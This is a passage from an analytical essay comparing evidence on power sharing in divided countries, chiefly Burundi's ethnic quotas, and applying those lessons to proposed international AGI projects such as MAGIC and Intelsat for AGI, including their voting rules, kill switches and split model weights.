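Five countries are too few to show how well power sharing usually works. Belgium is rich and belongs to the European Union, while Cyprus in 1960 was a new state with Greek and Turkish troops on its soil, so it is hard to say how much their constitutions explain their different outcomes. Political scientists have therefore compared dozens of countries. Their results conflict, partly because they measure different things and partly because countries don't adopt power sharing at random.

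### Counting the promises in a peace deal

The best-known favourable result comes from Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*. They examined the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998 and classified the power-sharing terms of each settlement as political, territorial, military or economic. Using survival analysis, a method for estimating what makes something last longer or end sooner, they found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement contained more kinds of power sharing. They argue that several guarantees together make former enemies feel safe. For example, a party that loses an election may still have its own officers in the army.

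*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) notes that all but one of the study's 38 settlements contained some power sharing. The study can therefore compare different degrees of power sharing, but it can hardly show how settlements with power sharing differ from those without it. The sample also leaves out wars that one side won.

Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*, repeated the later, book-length version of this analysis with newer data. They coded 286 agreements from 60 countries, signed between 1989 and 2016, and looked at whether violence resumed within five years. Each additional kind of power sharing was associated with a 17 per cent lower risk of renewed violence, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The repeat was not exact, because they left territorial self-government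 out of the count.

Only one kind of power sharing clearly helped when each was tested separately. Agreements that gave the rival groups seats on commissions and similar bodies were 8 per cent more likely to survive than agreements with no power sharing. I would not rely much on this result, because when many provisions are tested at once, one will often look effective by chance. Agreements that reserved places in the army had 2.7 times the risk of renewed conflict, though the evidence for that was weaker. This is probably because negotiators put army quotas into agreements where the two sides trust each other least, not because the quotas restart wars.

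### Why a simple comparison misleads

The selection problem can bias the evidence in either direction. Power sharing will look less effective than it is if countries adopt it mainly where war is already likely. But if rivals adopt it mainly when they are already willing to settle, it will get credit for a peace that would have come anyway.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 countries have a high risk of civil war, another 100 have a low risk, and power sharing always cuts the risk by a third.

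| | War with power sharing | War without it |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in a high-risk country | 40% | 60% |
| True risk in a low-risk country | 10% | 15% |
| What a researcher sees if 80 high-risk and 20 low-risk countries adopt it | 34% | 24% |
| What a researcher sees if 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk countries adopt it | 16% | 51% |

Power sharing has the same true effect in the third and fourth rows, but it seems to cause wars in the third and to prevent two-thirds of them in the fourth.

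Real countries seem to show both patterns. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, found that guaranteed places in government were common in states that had recently been at war, which suggests that simple comparisons understate how well these guarantees work. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, found that the way a war ended influenced whether a country adopted power sharing, and that power sharing did not stop wars from recurring. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, however, concludes that sharing executive power works better than its reputation suggests.

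Hartzell and Hoddie's sample avoids part of the problem because it includes only enemies who had reached some agreement. But those who agreed on four kinds of power sharing may already have been more willing to live together than those who agreed on one.

### Sharing office, dividing territory and limiting power

Kaare Strøm, Scott Gates, Benjamin Graham and colleagues split power sharing into parts. Their dataset records 19 institutions in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010, and the institutions fall into three clusters. Inclusive arrangements put several groups in office together, through grand coalitions, vetoes, reserved posts and mixed armies. Dispersive arrangements give power to regional governments. Constraining arrangements limit what anyone in office can do, for instance through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protection of religious freedom.

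The first two clusters cover most of what Lijphart recommended. The third, constraining arrangements, is not among his four devices, and some scholars would not call it power sharing. Yet Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found that only constraining arrangements reduced the risk of civil war. They argue that a cabinet seat protects a group's leaders, while courts and civil liberties protect the ordinary people a rebel leader would need to recruit.

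Graham and colleagues studied whether power sharing helps democracies survive. They took every democracy from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down, and estimated how its institutions in one year affected its chance of still being a democracy five years later. That chance was 95.1 per cent on average. It was 97.5 per cent for a country with constraints one standard deviation stronger than average, which is about half the average risk of failure. Inclusive and dispersive arrangements made no clear difference.

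The results were different for democracies that had fought a civil war in the previous ten years. Moving from weak constraints (the 10th percentile) to strong ones (the 90th) raised the chance of surviving five years by 20.9 per cent. The same increase in inclusive arrangements raised that chance by 8.3 per cent, while in dispersive arrangements it lowered the chance by 19.7 per cent. Graham and colleagues think that regional self-government after a war gives local leaders money, and sometimes police forces, that they can use to challenge the state. These figures are based on only 31 separate periods of democracy, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

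Inclusive arrangements also protected against "self-coups", in which an elected leader seizes extra power, but not against military coups or renewed war. A leader who shares a cabinet with rivals is easier to watch. In one version of the analysis, though, inclusive arrangements made democracy less likely to last in countries with no recent civil war.

This study addresses selection more carefully than most. The five-year gap makes it less likely that a looming crisis produced the institutions. The results also held up when the study used only differences in institutions that older facts can explain, such as whether a country inherited English common law. This check reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it, because a common-law inheritance might help democracy in other ways too, such as by encouraging trade. Strøm and colleagues also found that constraints were rare in states with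 current or recent civil wars, so countries that can keep their judges independent may already be more likely to stay peaceful.

### Rules on paper and power in practice

These studies all measure what constitutions and agreements promise. In *Power-sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) added data on which ethnic groups actually held office, and separated the effect the rules had by changing who governed from any effect they had in other ways.

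Rules for inclusive government brought more groups into government, and nearly all of their effect on conflict came through that change. Groups outside the government, which started 35 of the conflicts in the data, became less likely to rebel, but groups inside it, whose quarrels produced 15, became more likely to fight each other. Going from no inclusive rules to the full set raised the yearly risk of fighting inside the government by 0.023 percentage points and cut the risk of rebellion from outside by 0.017. Such wars are rare in any one year, so even real effects look small.

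These two effects roughly cancel out, which may explain why earlier studies that grouped all civil wars together found so little. Inviting a rival into a joint AI project could similarly reduce racing from outside but increase struggle within. Bormann and colleagues argue that their data should understate the effect of power sharing, because governments tend to adopt it when tensions are high. They also ran the analysis in reverse and found that sharing office in practice affected conflict whether or not a formal rule required it. In Switzerland, for example, the main parties share the cabinet although no law requires it.

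Parties to peace agreements often don't put power-sharing rules into practice. Bormann and colleagues cite a count by Jarstad and Nilsson, who found that the parties carried out about 75 per cent of political power-sharing pacts, 55 per cent of territorial ones and 34.5 per cent of military ones. Giving up exclusive control of an army is evidently harder than giving up some cabinet seats.

### What the sceptics tested

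The most cited sceptical study is Selway and Templeman's *The Myth of Consociationalism?* (2012). It compares proportional with majority elections, parliamentary with presidential government, and federal with unitary states, across 106 political regimes in 101 countries. Selway and Templeman argue that earlier work used poor data and ignored the possibility that an institution could help in one society and hurt in another. They found that proportional elections and parliamentary government were associated with more conflict in ethnically diverse countries. The effect of federalism was unclear.

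This is strong evidence against the standard advice for divided countries, but weaker evidence about consociational government itself, because a country can hold proportional elections without a grand coalition or any veto. Bormann and colleagues left both electoral rules and parliamentary government out of their measure for that reason.

Wilson (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Limits of Consociationalism*, thinks the finding also depends on assuming that diversity has a linear effect. The dangerous societies are those with middling diversity, where a few large groups face each other. In a country with dozens of small groups, none can hope to dominate. Using data from 1900 to 2000, he found that proportional elections and parliamentary government were associated with more conflict at middling levels of diversity and less at the highest levels. Federalism showed nearly the reverse pattern,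 with the greatest risk in the most diverse countries.

Wilson's result seems to conflict with Lijphart's preference for a small number of segments. The two are compatible if having fewer segments makes a deal easier to reach but also makes the fight worse when there isn't one.

Combining parts of consociational and majoritarian systems may be risky. Schulte and Trinn analysed 556 regions and other subnational cases in 21 divided postwar countries that were neither full democracies nor full dictatorships. The complete consociational package and consistent majority rule were both associated with less violence, to about the same degree, while mixtures of the two were associated with more. If that is right, Hartzell and Hoddie's advice to add more kinds of power sharing could backfire in a state that otherwise stays majoritarian.

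The studies agree on less than their titles suggest. Putting rivals in government together probably helps after a civil war and does little elsewhere. Limits on power have the most consistent record, but troubled countries also find them the hardest institutions to establish. The parties' conduct matters more than the agreement they sign, which is easiest to see in Burundi because it followed its quotas closely.

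### An army that neither group could use alone

By the usual estimate, about 85 per cent of Burundians are Hutu and 14 per cent are Tutsi, but Tutsi officers controlled the army from the 1960s. Soldiers killed at least 100,000 Hutu in 1972. In October 1993, three months after Melchior Ndadaye took office as the first Hutu president, Tutsi soldiers murdered him. The civil war that followed killed about 300,000 people. Hutu leaders had learned that winning an election did them little good while Tutsi officers controlled the army, and many Tutsi believed that only the army protected them from a massacre.

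The Arusha Agreement of August 2000 dealt with both fears by requiring ethnic parity in the security forces. According to Egmont Institute (2020), parity applied to the army, the police and the intelligence service and was meant to end decades of Tutsi dominance. No ethnic group could supply more than half of the members. Tutsi thus kept a share of the posts more than three times their share of the population, and the Hutu majority gained half of a force that had long excluded it. Either group would now need help from the other's soldiers to carry out a coup or a massacre.

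The political quotas were less generous to the Tutsi minority. Hutu could hold up to 60 per cent of the seats in the cabinet and the National Assembly and Tutsi 40 per cent, while the Senate was split equally. Many Tutsi parties felt pressured to sign and did so with formal reservations, according to 50 Shades of Federalism's *Burundi*, which gives neighbouring heads of state much of the credit for the deal's survival.

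The main Hutu rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, had not signed the Arusha peace agreement. It joined through six further agreements in 2002 and 2003, which are listed in the British Academy's *Navigating inclusion in peace settlements Burundi*. Under these agreements it became a political party and received 40 per cent of the officer posts in the new army. The army therefore had to balance former enemies as well as ethnic groups.

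Cyprus had failed at this stage, when its leaders could not agree whether Greek and Turkish Cypriots should serve in the same companies. Burundi put former rebels and the soldiers who had fought them into the same units. From 2007 it also sent troops to the African Union mission in Somalia, and the foreign pay gave both sides a reason to keep the army together.

In *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?* (2013), the political scientist Cyrus Samii tested whether serving together changed soldiers' ethnic attitudes. He used the army's mandatory retirement ages as a natural experiment, comparing men just over the limit, who had left, with very similar men just under it, who stayed and served in the integrated force. Those who stayed showed less ethnic prejudice, and integration did not make them think of themselves more in ethnic terms. The comparison largely avoids selection bias because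 soldiers stayed or left based on their age, not their attitudes. However, the study covers only one army, and it measures how soldiers regarded each other rather than whom they would obey in a crisis.

In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) studied 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. They found that peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully carried out those terms. Some of that must again be a selection effect, since a side planning another war has little reason to merge its troops with the enemy's.

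### One party fills both halves

Burundi's quotas reserved posts for Tutsi individuals, not for the parties that Tutsi voters supported. Tutsi parties saw this loophole before the first election and demanded in 2004 that the Tutsi share go to them, but they lost the argument. The CNDD-FDD then recruited its own Tutsi candidates and won the 2005 election, after which it could fill every ethnic quota with its own members.

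The article *Exclusionary Governance in Burundi* reports that the new rulers consolidated power so quickly that observers were stunned. After disputed local elections in 2010, most of the opposition boycotted the rest of that year's voting, and the CNDD-FDD won more than three-quarters of the seats in the National Assembly. *Presidents, ministers and governors*, which studies who held the key ministries and provincial governorships from 2001 to 2020, argues that dominant politicians exploited loopholes in the power-sharing design.

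The rules could still stop the party in March 2014, when President Pierre Nkurunziza's government tried to amend the constitution and fell one vote short of the required four-fifths of the National Assembly. A year later Nkurunziza announced that he would run for a third term, which his opponents said the Arusha Agreement forbade. The Constitutional Court allowed him to run, after its vice-president had fled the country and said that the judges were under threat.

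Protests filled the capital, and for a time soldiers stood between the demonstrators and the police. On 13 May 2015 General Godefroid Niyombare, a Hutu and a former CNDD-FDD commander, announced a coup, which failed within two days. Hutu and Tutsi soldiers fought on both sides, so the army split over the president rather than along ethnic lines. This is the best evidence that parity worked, since a crisis of this kind had led to mass ethnic killing in Burundi in 1993.

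Parity did not protect the officers who had served in the old army, however. Over the following months many of them were killed, arrested or forced out, and the government relied increasingly on the police, the intelligence service and the Imbonerakure, the ruling party's youth league, to which no ethnic quota applied. Judges at the International Criminal Court later put the dead at 1,200 or more between April 2015 and May 2017. About 400,000 people fled the country. The quota limited how many soldiers came from each group, but it did not settle who chose the commanders or stop the party from building another force. (Joint custody of an AI model's weights could have the same weakness if one member appointed most of the keyholders.)

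Nkurunziza won his third term in July 2015. He then changed the constitution by referendum, which avoided the four-fifths vote he had lost in 2014. Officially, 73 per cent of voters approved the new text in May 2018.

| | 2005 constitution | 2018 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic shares in cabinet and National Assembly | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi | Unchanged |
| Ethnic limit in the army | No group above half | Unchanged |
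| Votes needed for an ordinary law | Two-thirds | More than half |
| Cabinet posts for other parties | Guaranteed to parties with over 5% of the vote | No guarantee |
| Vice-presidents | Two, from different groups and parties | One, alongside a new prime minister |
| President's term | Five years | Seven years |

The changes removed the rules that had forced the ruling party to deal with other parties and kept the ones that it could satisfy alone. The old two-thirds requirement had let Tutsi members, who held 40 per cent of the seats, block a law if they voted together. Once many of them belonged to the ruling CNDD-FDD, the requirement was more useful to opposition parties than to the Tutsi as a group. In August 2019 parliament even extended ethnic quotas to the Constitutional Court.

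Despite this record, the quotas had some value. Vandeginste and Raffoul argued in a 2023 policy brief that although the ruling party had "evaded and eroded" the quotas, they had made ethnicity less important in Burundian politics. Many Burundians who remember 1972 or 1993 would count that as a large achievement. A quota protects people from the danger its designers had in mind, which at Arusha was rule by one ethnic group rather than by one party with members from both.

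Under the 2018 constitution, even the quotas were no longer permanent. The Senate had five years to decide whether to end or extend those in the cabinet, the legislature and the judiciary, and it opened its review on 31 July 2023. The quotas still applied when Burundi elected a new National Assembly on 5 June 2025. By then the authorities had recognised a rival leadership of the largest opposition party, which kept the party's founder, Agathon Rwasa, out of the race. The CNDD-FDD won about 96 per cent of the vote and all 100 elected seats, including every seat that went to a Tutsi.

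## MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI: two plans for a single international project

Burundi's Tutsi kept their guaranteed seats while one party took over the government, and the smaller members of a joint AI project could likewise end up with seats but little influence. This would depend largely on the voting rules, which most proposals leave vague. MAGIC, an early plan, has no voting rule, but the later Intelsat for AGI defines its rules precisely enough that we can work out who would win each kind of vote.

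### MAGIC, a monopoly without a voting rule

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would work at one of the most secure sites on Earth, cut off from the internet. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere else. They would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, and through export controls on advanced chips. Narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would stay legal.

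The researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and redesign them so that people could understand and limit them. They would build stronger models only after proving that these were safe. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new treatments, which cost little to share with every member. Miotti (2023) added an emergency system in *Taking control*. Officials would watch for dangerous developments, raise an alarm and use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model from use. They would practise this in regular drills.

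The case for a monopoly is that testing a finished model may come too late if the model becomes dangerous during training, and that a developer without competitors has less reason to cut corners. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that central control could slow safety research, because many independent groups usually make faster progress than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise. They also expect computing power to become a weaker guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve, so members would have to keep lowering the threshold.

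The two papers deliberately leave out whether governments would accept such a plan and what laws would enforce it. They also leave out who would run the institution, and neither describes a board, a way of counting votes or a veto. The United States and China might champion the project together, and every other country could join and influence the direction of AI, but the papers don't explain how. Miotti writes that MAGIC could build powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had convincing evidence of safety. Neither paper has a procedure for resolving a disagreement if Washington found the evidence convincing and Beijing did not.

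MAGIC does have a default outcome, though, because its researchers stop building and wait for new evidence if they cannot prove a design safe. A deadlock about safety would therefore leave AI no more capable than before, which suits the plan's purpose. But a deadlock about the threshold would keep the old one in force while better algorithms made it easier to build dangerous models beneath it. A deadlock about the kill switch would also be dangerous, because a deployed model keeps running until someone acts. Miotti does not say whether one country's regulators could act alone.

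Members might also vote without knowing much about MAGIC's research. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting the research before sharing it with outside researchers, even those from member states. The people vetting it would know far more than most of the governments they answered to.

### How Intelsat shared its votes

The second plan takes its structure from Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set up this global satellite network with its allies in the 1960s. The Soviet Union had put the first person in space, but the Americans led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win influence in developing countries. The most likely alternative was a private network, owned by AT&T, that would have served mainly rich countries.

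The United States had the technology and money to build the satellite system alone, but it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow American ones. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. American officials had kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country.

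Votes in Intelsat followed each member's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

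The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with the support of all three non-European allies, so a united Europe could delay a launch for two months but could stop it only if Canada, Australia or Japan also withheld support.

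This rule was a way to break deadlocks, and in one respect a better one than Belgium's alarm bell, because the Flemish majority can wait out the alarm bell's thirty days, whereas the United States still had to win over another member. Most Intelsat decisions were unanimous. The members may have compromised before voting, or the smaller ones may have seen little point in voting against a country that already had a majority.

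American dominance of Intelsat ended through a renegotiation planned from the start. The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent ones, a concession to the Europeans, who expected their technology to catch up. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and gave every country one vote in a new assembly, while other bodies had weighted voting. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system, gave up that role by 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

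Cyprus and Lebanon changed their founding shares only after armed conflict, while Intelsat's members negotiated the change to theirs. But the United States had much less to lose by giving up control. Intelsat had reached global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and the Americans had always expected to lose influence later in exchange for a quick agreement. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, so the members never had to share their most sensitive equipment.

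Forethought accepts that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did. It also notes that the United States might refuse to trade future influence for speed if it expected its lead to grow. The second point is the most serious problem with the comparison with Intelsat, because an AGI project could leave its strongest member further ahead after ten years than at the start.

### The shares in Intelsat for AGI

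In January 2026, Forethought published Intelsat for AGI by the philosopher William MacAskill, who had earlier written the Intelsat history with Rose Hadshar. The nine founding members he proposes are the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which host essential parts of the semiconductor industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China might be more willing to join later. He also leaves out China, because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

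The members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. That would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept this in return for a lead large enough to let the developers slow down at critical points.

Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides as follows:

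| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and companies | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained frontier models without permission or attacked the members. Half of the reserved equity would be split equally among these countries, and half in proportion to population. Companies could buy equity and collect profits but would have no votes.

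MacAskill does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent. An equal split would give each just under 1.9 per cent. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get well under 1 per cent and could have no seat on the board, because he would give seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment.

### Who would win the votes

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would always have at least 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide these alone. The other members could try to persuade it, but each would have zero voting power by the measure Schwartz used for Northern Ireland's parties, which counts how often a voter can change the outcome.

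Major decisions, such as choosing the developer, setting the AI's values and deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States might reach this threshold alone too, depending on who buys the equity for sale.

Suppose first that the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. If companies buy all of the equity for sale, only 77 per cent of the total equity carries votes. The United States then has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is more than two-thirds. It would have the same share on the first day, before anyone had bought the equity for sale. If other countries buy all of it instead, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes and the nine founders together have 67 per cent. Losing one founder with an average share would put them below two-thirds.

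With 52 per cent of the equity, the United States has at least two-thirds of the votes only while no more than 78 per cent of the equity can vote. It would drop below two-thirds as soon as other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points for sale.

However, the reserved equity may not carry votes. MacAskill ties votes to equity, which suggests it would. But he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries can receive reserved equity without joining or investing. If the reserved equity carries no votes, the United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

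| Who buys the 23% for sale | US share if reserved equity votes | All founders | US share if it does not | All founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 67.5% | 87.0% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Half companies, half countries | 58.8% | 75.7% | 66.2% | 85.4% |
| Countries only | 52.0% | 67.0% | 57.8% | 74.4% |

The 52 per cent of votes in the plan's summary is therefore a minimum. The United States would also have a reason to prefer companies as buyers. The project would sell the equity in stages. MacAskill does not list the timing or size of these sales among the major decisions, so the United States could probably set them alone.

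The smaller founders' main protection is a second condition, under which at least two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) must also agree to a major decision. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four could block the decision. If the United States votes yes and already has two-thirds of the votes, each of the other founders could change the result in 35 of the 128 possible combinations of the remaining seven founders' votes, or about 27 per cent. Without the second condition, none of them could then change it.

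MacAskill includes this condition in the body of the plan but omits it from the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be a mistake. But if governments signed the draft as written, the United States could start by choosing the developer and the AI's values without any ally's support.

Even with both conditions, the United States would keep a veto, because the other countries could never have more than 48 per cent of the votes and no major decision could pass without American support. Enforcing the members' agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty for its own violations. Stopping a training run is not listed as a major decision. The project would follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, but if that policy did not require a pause, the United States could decide alone whether to have one.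 MacAskill values the project largely because it could slow down at the right moment, but the other members would mostly have to trust the United States to do so.

The plan also lacks anything like Intelsat's 60-day rule. If four founders objected to deploying a model, it would stay out of use until they changed their minds. This default is cautious, but it could be harmful if the model were needed urgently, for instance to defend against a rival's cyberattacks.

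### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's plan would restrain the United States through physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. To deter an American takeover, the data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access.

The plan does not say whether "access" to a switch means that one founder could use it alone. If it does, New Zealand could shut down a project in which it had almost no equity. If all nine founders had to agree, the United States could block any shutdown, so the others could not use the switches against it. A threshold between one and nine would let the others act without the United States, but a low threshold makes a mistaken shutdown more likely, and a high one makes it harder to shut down the project in a real emergency.

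In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same plan, MacAskill concedes, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This makes it clear who may act and limits the damage one frightened government could do. But it would leave the Americans with their own chips, so the other founders could slow a takeover but not stop it.

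The other safeguard is to split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that six of the nine must cooperate to decrypt them. MacAskill mentions one way to do this, Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in 1979.

For example, suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The secret would be the key to the encrypted weights rather than the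 weights themselves.

This would give the founders a more equal say than the project's votes do. The United States would hold one part out of nine, the same as New Zealand. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, and any six could unlock them without American consent. The United States might find the latter even harder to accept than the kill switches.

Splitting the key would also give the least protection while a model was in use, when protection would matter most. The split key protects a stored model, but an ordinary data centre has to decrypt the weights to run it, and whoever controls the machines could then try to copy them. The founders could not take back a copy that somebody had already made. MacAskill attaches the condition "if technically feasible" to the whole idea and calls for very strong security throughout the project.

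### The reasons for accepting American dominance

MacAskill's first requirement is a plan that governments might actually agree to. He thinks the United States is essential and would not accept a smaller share. Without the project, AGI would probably be under American control alone, in either a government programme or private companies. In return for joining, the Americans would get foreign money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also apply pressure, for instance by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. They would bargain better if they formed a coalition first, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks.

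Speed is another reason for having few founders and a dominant partner. The Intelsat negotiators finished only two years after Congress passed the law that began the process. MacAskill would also make his arrangement temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

He worries more about dictatorship. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. If AGI quickly led to much more capable systems, the project could automate the economy, build an army and disarm its rivals, and its board would decide what those systems did. If several governments shared control of the board and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

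MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country. He cites a 24-country survey in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to take part. He also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a far greater gain than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. He treats representation here as a matter of scale, and people in the excluded countries could fairly object that they would still have no say. He calls his own list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world.

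The argument about dictatorship also counts against some of MacAskill's own rules, because an authoritarian American government would win every ordinary vote and could block any penalty. The other founders could resist only through the six-of-nine condition, the split weights and the kill switches. MacAskill either left each of these out of his draft treaty, isn't sure it is feasible, or doubts that the United States would accept it.

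Intelsat for AGI would fix each country's voting power because AGI might let a country increase its population very fast, perhaps with digital citizens, and so take over any system that allocated votes by population. It acknowledges that the fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate, as they did in Lebanon. The planned renegotiation is meant to deal with this, but the paper doesn't say what would happen if the talks failed. If the interim terms then continued, the United States would have little reason to accept worse ones, especially if AGI had made it stronger.

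MacAskill has other doubts. A project run by several governments might be slow and bureaucratic, which could let competitors catch up or lead to serious safety mistakes. It might also concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant about creating such an unusual institution since he first wrote the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will have a fairly small effect on its own progress and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

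### How the plans use the four devices

The rules of both plans, and of the original Intelsat, can be sorted by Lijphart's four devices.

| Device | MAGIC | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | Membership open to all states, but no joint board | Joint committee | Board seats for countries with over 1% of investment |
| Mutual veto | None | US always; united Europeans on some subjects, for 60 days on others | US on major decisions; any four founders on major decisions and on decryption |
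| Proportionality | Fair sharing of benefits, with no formula | Votes follow use | Votes and profits follow equity; computing power split equally between the US and the other founders |
| Segmental autonomy | Members free to train models below 10^24 operations | Members own and run their ground stations | Members free to train models below 10^27 operations |

MAGIC covers what its members must give up in more detail than how they would govern together. Intelsat for AGI uses all four consociational devices, but its grand coalition means little when one member can decide most questions alone. Its proportional votes also favour the strongest member, whereas Cyprus's quotas gave extra weight to the weaker community. Only the six-of-nine condition and the split model weights treat New Zealand and the United States as equals.

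The kill switches are hard to classify in consociational terms, because a veto blocks one decision and leaves the institution working, while a kill switch would stop the work. If a single founder could use it, it would most resemble the power of either of Northern Ireland's two largest parties to bring down the executive.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments have recently discussed joint oversight of frontier AI much more seriously, but not joint development. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish presidency published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to test models before release and to allow independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

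A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Four of MacAskill's nine founders were on the original list: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. They could form part of the coalition MacAskill wants before any talks with Washington, but they have not proposed to build AI together.

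The institution they describe resembles the first two stages of MAGIC's emergency system. It could help detect a danger and call governments together, but it would have no kill switch, laboratory or monopoly. Their description does not specify what the governments would do after they met.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) goes further on practical matters. Nine governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed it on 9 November with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating models and to sharing information about serious incidents. The companies also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models, even during training. But the companies would control those mechanisms themselves, and the declaration gives no government a vote on another's AI.

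The United States and China are holding their own talks. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

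The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

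These talks bring together the two countries that MAGIC would most need. But a ban on frontier training outside one shared laboratory would require each to inspect the other's data centres and give up its own leading projects. They have not agreed to anything like this. The chip restrictions suggest that the United States still wants to stay ahead of China. That fits MacAskill's assumption that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but it does not show that the United States would share control with its allies.

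## The European Future AI Initiative and a CERN for AI

On 2 December 2026, seven European governments and the European Commission launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which goes further than any of that autumn's talks on oversight. EFAI would be far smaller than MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, and it doesn't require others to stop training models. But it has funding and government backing, and its founders still have to settle most of the rules for controlling it.

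### A laboratory with seven founders

The founding states of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, describes a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. It would take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university.

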